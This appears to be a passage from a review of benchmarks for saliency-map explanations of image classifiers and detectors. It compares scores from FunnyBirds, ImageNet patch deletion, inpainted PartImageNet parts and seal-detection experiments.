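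So in more than nine cases out of ten, a bird missing one part still matches only one species, and an ideal classifier's probability for that species would not change. The logit can still fall, but the training labels don't determine how far, or which part should cause the largest fall. The ranking that a map has to match may therefore depend partly on chance variation in training. This variation seems to matter little for the averages, since retraining the classifier changed the single-deletion score by at most about 0.03 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked.

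### Keeping, deleting and contrasting parts

Two other checks use a list of important parts instead of a ranking. A part counts as important if its summed score exceeds a set percentage of the map's total. The preservation check removes all the parts that aren't on the list, which should leave the prediction unchanged. The deletion check removes the parts on the list, which should change the prediction.

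A map that marked all five parts would do very well on both checks. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalize maps for marking parts or background objects that hardly matter, meaning those whose removal lowers the target logit by less than 5%. Their completeness score combines this penalty with the two checks and a comparison against the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. They choose the percentage that best balances marking too little against marking too much.

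The target-sensitivity check compares the saliency maps for two species. Suppose the bird in the image has the wings and tail of species A and the beak and feet of species B. The scores on the wings and tail should sum to more in the map for A than in the map for B, and the scores on the beak and feet should sum to more in the map for B. Each correct comparison earns half a point. If one map has higher scores everywhere, only one comparison is correct, so the result is 0.5.

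This contrast is easier than albatross against fulmar because the evidence for A and the evidence for B are on different parts of the bird, so an accurate map of a single logit can pass. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.93 for target sensitivity on a VGG16, although it did badly for the runner-up in the two-species test on the same type of network.

### Results for 24 pairs

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method, and the next table shows 12 of them. Correctness is the single-deletion score, and contrastivity is the target-sensitivity score.

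| Classifier | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
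| Vision transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| BagNet | Built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet | Built in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The methods do worst on correctness. The best score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. The correlation is only 0.10 for Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 and −0.52 for ProtoPNet, which therefore tends to rank the parts backwards. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods may find the important areas but not reliably show how important each one is, or that a map with one score per place may be too simple to describe the classifier.

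The classifier affects the score about as much as the method does. Switching from the VGG16 to the ResNet-50 lowers correctness by 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for RISE. Part of Grad-CAM's drop may come from its grid, which is usually coarser on a ResNet-50 and should make small parts such as eyes harder to separate. A coarser grid can't explain RISE's drop, because RISE's masks don't depend on the network's grid.

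BagNet has the highest average of the three scores, 0.90. It classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a map of separate scores describes it well. The bird's parts should also have nearly independent effects on its output, as the single-deletion score assumes. Among methods that work on any of the three standard networks, Integrated Gradients has the best average. The published averages for LIME, which marks each pixel as important or not, and for attention rollout are misleadingly low because they include zeros for checks that can't be applied to these methods.

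ProtoPNet's poor result fits what Xu-Darme and colleagues found on photographs. Removing background objects almost never lowered its target logit by 5% or more, yet 26.3% of the image patches it displayed touched none of the bird's five parts. Some of these patches may lie on the bird's body, but many of the examples show only background. Only 510 of 1,000 patches shared a part with the prototype they were supposed to resemble.

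*SIC* (2025) later used the same benchmark to test a classifier that explains its predictions by similarity to example images, and reports scores of 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for correctness and 0.95 for contrastivity. *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies the idea of a purpose-built collection to synthetic medical images.

### ConEx and the pixel tests

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *ConEx*, so the rankings can be compared. Their method builds a map from named features such as "yellow beak". It locates each feature in the image, blacks it out, and weights it by the relative fall in the class probability. The next table shows percentage scores for a ResNet50 trained on CUB-200-2011 photographs, and scores for the ResNet-50 that Hesse and colleagues published with FunnyBirds.

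| Method | Insertion, CUB (higher is better) | Deletion, CUB (lower is better) | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.47 | 8.19 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| IIA | 58.13 | 9.21 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Score-CAM | 57.64 | 11.82 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Ablation-CAM | 56.82 | 12.14 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 55.73 | 12.63 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 54.67 | 13.28 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

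The six methods rank in the same order on contrastivity as on insertion and deletion. The order is also the same on completeness and correctness, except that Ablation-CAM rises from fourth to second. This looks like good support for the pixel tests, especially since the classifiers and images are different.

However, Elisha and colleagues used FunnyBirds to test only the methods that did best in their pixel tests. They left out Integrated Gradients, which came eighth of nine on insertion for the CUB photographs, although its deletion score of 11.42 was the third best. In the original FunnyBirds results for a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had higher completeness and contrastivity than ConEx has in their results, and lower correctness. This comparison is only rough, because the two papers' contrastivity scores for Grad-CAM differ by 0.10. Still, the method they left out probably ranks differently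 on FunnyBirds than on the pixel tests.

ConEx also had an advantage on FunnyBirds. Elisha and colleagues gave it the five removable parts as its features, so it divided the bird the same way the test did. Its weights come from hiding one feature at a time, which is close to the single-deletion test itself. Even so, its correctness of 0.64 means an average rank correlation of only 0.28. One reason may be that ConEx measures the fall in probability, which should often be close to zero when the other four parts still identify the species.

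### Removing one patch from a photograph

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted the FunnyBirds single-deletion test to ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, set one patch at a time to zero, and correlated the resulting falls in the target logit with the map's sums over the patches. Before the test, they fine-tuned the classifier on photographs, half of which had one random patch missing. Without fine-tuning, removing the most damaging patch from each photograph cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 42%. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, so part of the original fall came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with missing patches.

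They then compared these scores with those from incremental deletion (the procedure behind deletion curves) and FunnyBirds. Higher is better in every column of the next table. Random maps score about 0 in the single-patch column and 0.5 in the FunnyBirds column.

| Method | Incremental deletion, ImageNet | Single patch, ImageNet | Single part, FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
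| RISE | 0.480 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from uniform noise | 0.198 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from black | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.124 | 0.070 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM does far better than Integrated Gradients on incremental deletion, but one version of Integrated Gradients beats it on single patches and both versions beat it on FunnyBirds. The two single-deletion tests also disagree about which version is better, since Integrated Gradients does better starting from black on rendered birds and from noise on photographs. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that the best choice depends on the dataset. The FunnyBirds scores in the table are all so close to chance that small differences between them mean little, but the scores still show that the order of methods on rendered birds may not carry over to photographs.

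In the 2024 paper, Hesse and colleagues also compared maps computed from the logit with maps computed from the probability. Using the probability lowered the single-patch score for almost every method, on both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and they conclude that maps of the logit are preferable. But their test measures the fall in the logit, so it favours logit maps, just as the two-species test favours maps of the probability.

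### Painting parts out of photographs

*Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) applied the body-part checks to real photographs. It used PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of objects' parts, and a generative model that painted background over the removed parts. Unlike a black patch, a good fill also removes the part's outline. No classifier needed retraining, because the altered photographs stayed closer to the originals than photographs with masked pixels did.

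Seven explanation methods, tested on four vision transformers, had single-deletion scores from 65 to 86, on a scale where random maps score about 50. The preservation check hardly distinguished between methods. On the basic transformer, all but one of the maps scored between 98.9 and 99.5, perhaps because the classifier recognised the object from almost any reasonable selection of parts.

Class-agnostic maps also did nearly as well as the others. On the same transformer, attention rollout scored 69.8 on single deletion and the best method scored 71.2. Removing whole parts makes the images more natural, but it doesn't by itself test whether a map explains a particular class.

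Badisa and Channappayya report that Beyond Intuition, the leading method under pixel masking, no longer had a clear advantage when they painted the parts out. They conclude that masking had favoured some methods. The choice between sums and averages also affects their own procedure, because they sum the map over each part for single deletion but average it for the deletion curves. The same map can therefore rank the parts differently in the two tests.

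### Seals replaced by ice

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, removed whole animals. Their network is a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence. They had fine-tuned it to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used the 44 of 76 test photographs in which it found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40, and outlined the seals with a segmentation model. A generative model then replaced the seals with ice or water, replaced them with boats, or put the original seals into 15 new scenes.

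One measure is the flip rate, the share of altered photographs in which no detection reaches a confidence of 0.40. The other is the confidence drop, the average fall in the highest confidence, counting any confidence below 0.40 as zero.

| Change | Altered photographs | Flip rate | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals replaced by ice or water | 44 | 81.8% | 0.588 |
| Seals replaced by boats | 44 | 59.1% | 0.451 |
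| Background replaced | 660 | 6.4% | 0.031 |

The detector relies much more on the seal than on the scenery, with some exceptions. The flip rate was 31.8% on beach backgrounds, and in some artificial scenes the detector misidentified clouds or studio equipment as seals.

The average confidence after removing the seals was 0.108, down from 0.696. The paper attributes this figure to the eight photographs that still had a detection, but each of those detections must have had a confidence of at least 0.40, so the figure is almost certainly the average over all 44 photographs, with the other 36 counted as zero. The eight would then average about 0.59, which is still fairly high. In those photographs, the detector may have found another seal nearby, since removing one sometimes raised the confidence for its neighbour, or the generative model may have painted something that resembled a seal.

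The results with boats depended heavily on the generative model. It produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector identified half of those boats as seals. In the other 24, the seal disappeared but no boat replaced it. Two similar-looking fills could also give opposite results, with no detection in one photograph and a confidence of 0.45 in the other.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector depends on fine details of the seal's body. Removing the whole seal can't show this, because a detector that responded to any dark, rounded shape would also stop detecting a seal. For future work, they propose removing only the head or neck.

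They also didn't score any saliency maps. The results imply that a map's scores should fall mostly on the seal, but a test for this would pass every map that covers the animal, including maps that disagree about which part of it matters. Such a test would be of little use for two similar bird species, since removing the whole bird removes the evidence for both.

The same group did compute maps in a companion study of a different seal detector, *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025). They altered important regions in or near the seals with a mask, noise or blur. The flip rates were 97.3% for masking, 80.0% for noise and 21.3% for blur. Zhou and colleagues think the blurred seals kept enough of their shape for the detector to recognise them. They also warn that all three changes can produce unfamiliar images, so the higher rate for masking may partly be a reaction to the mask.
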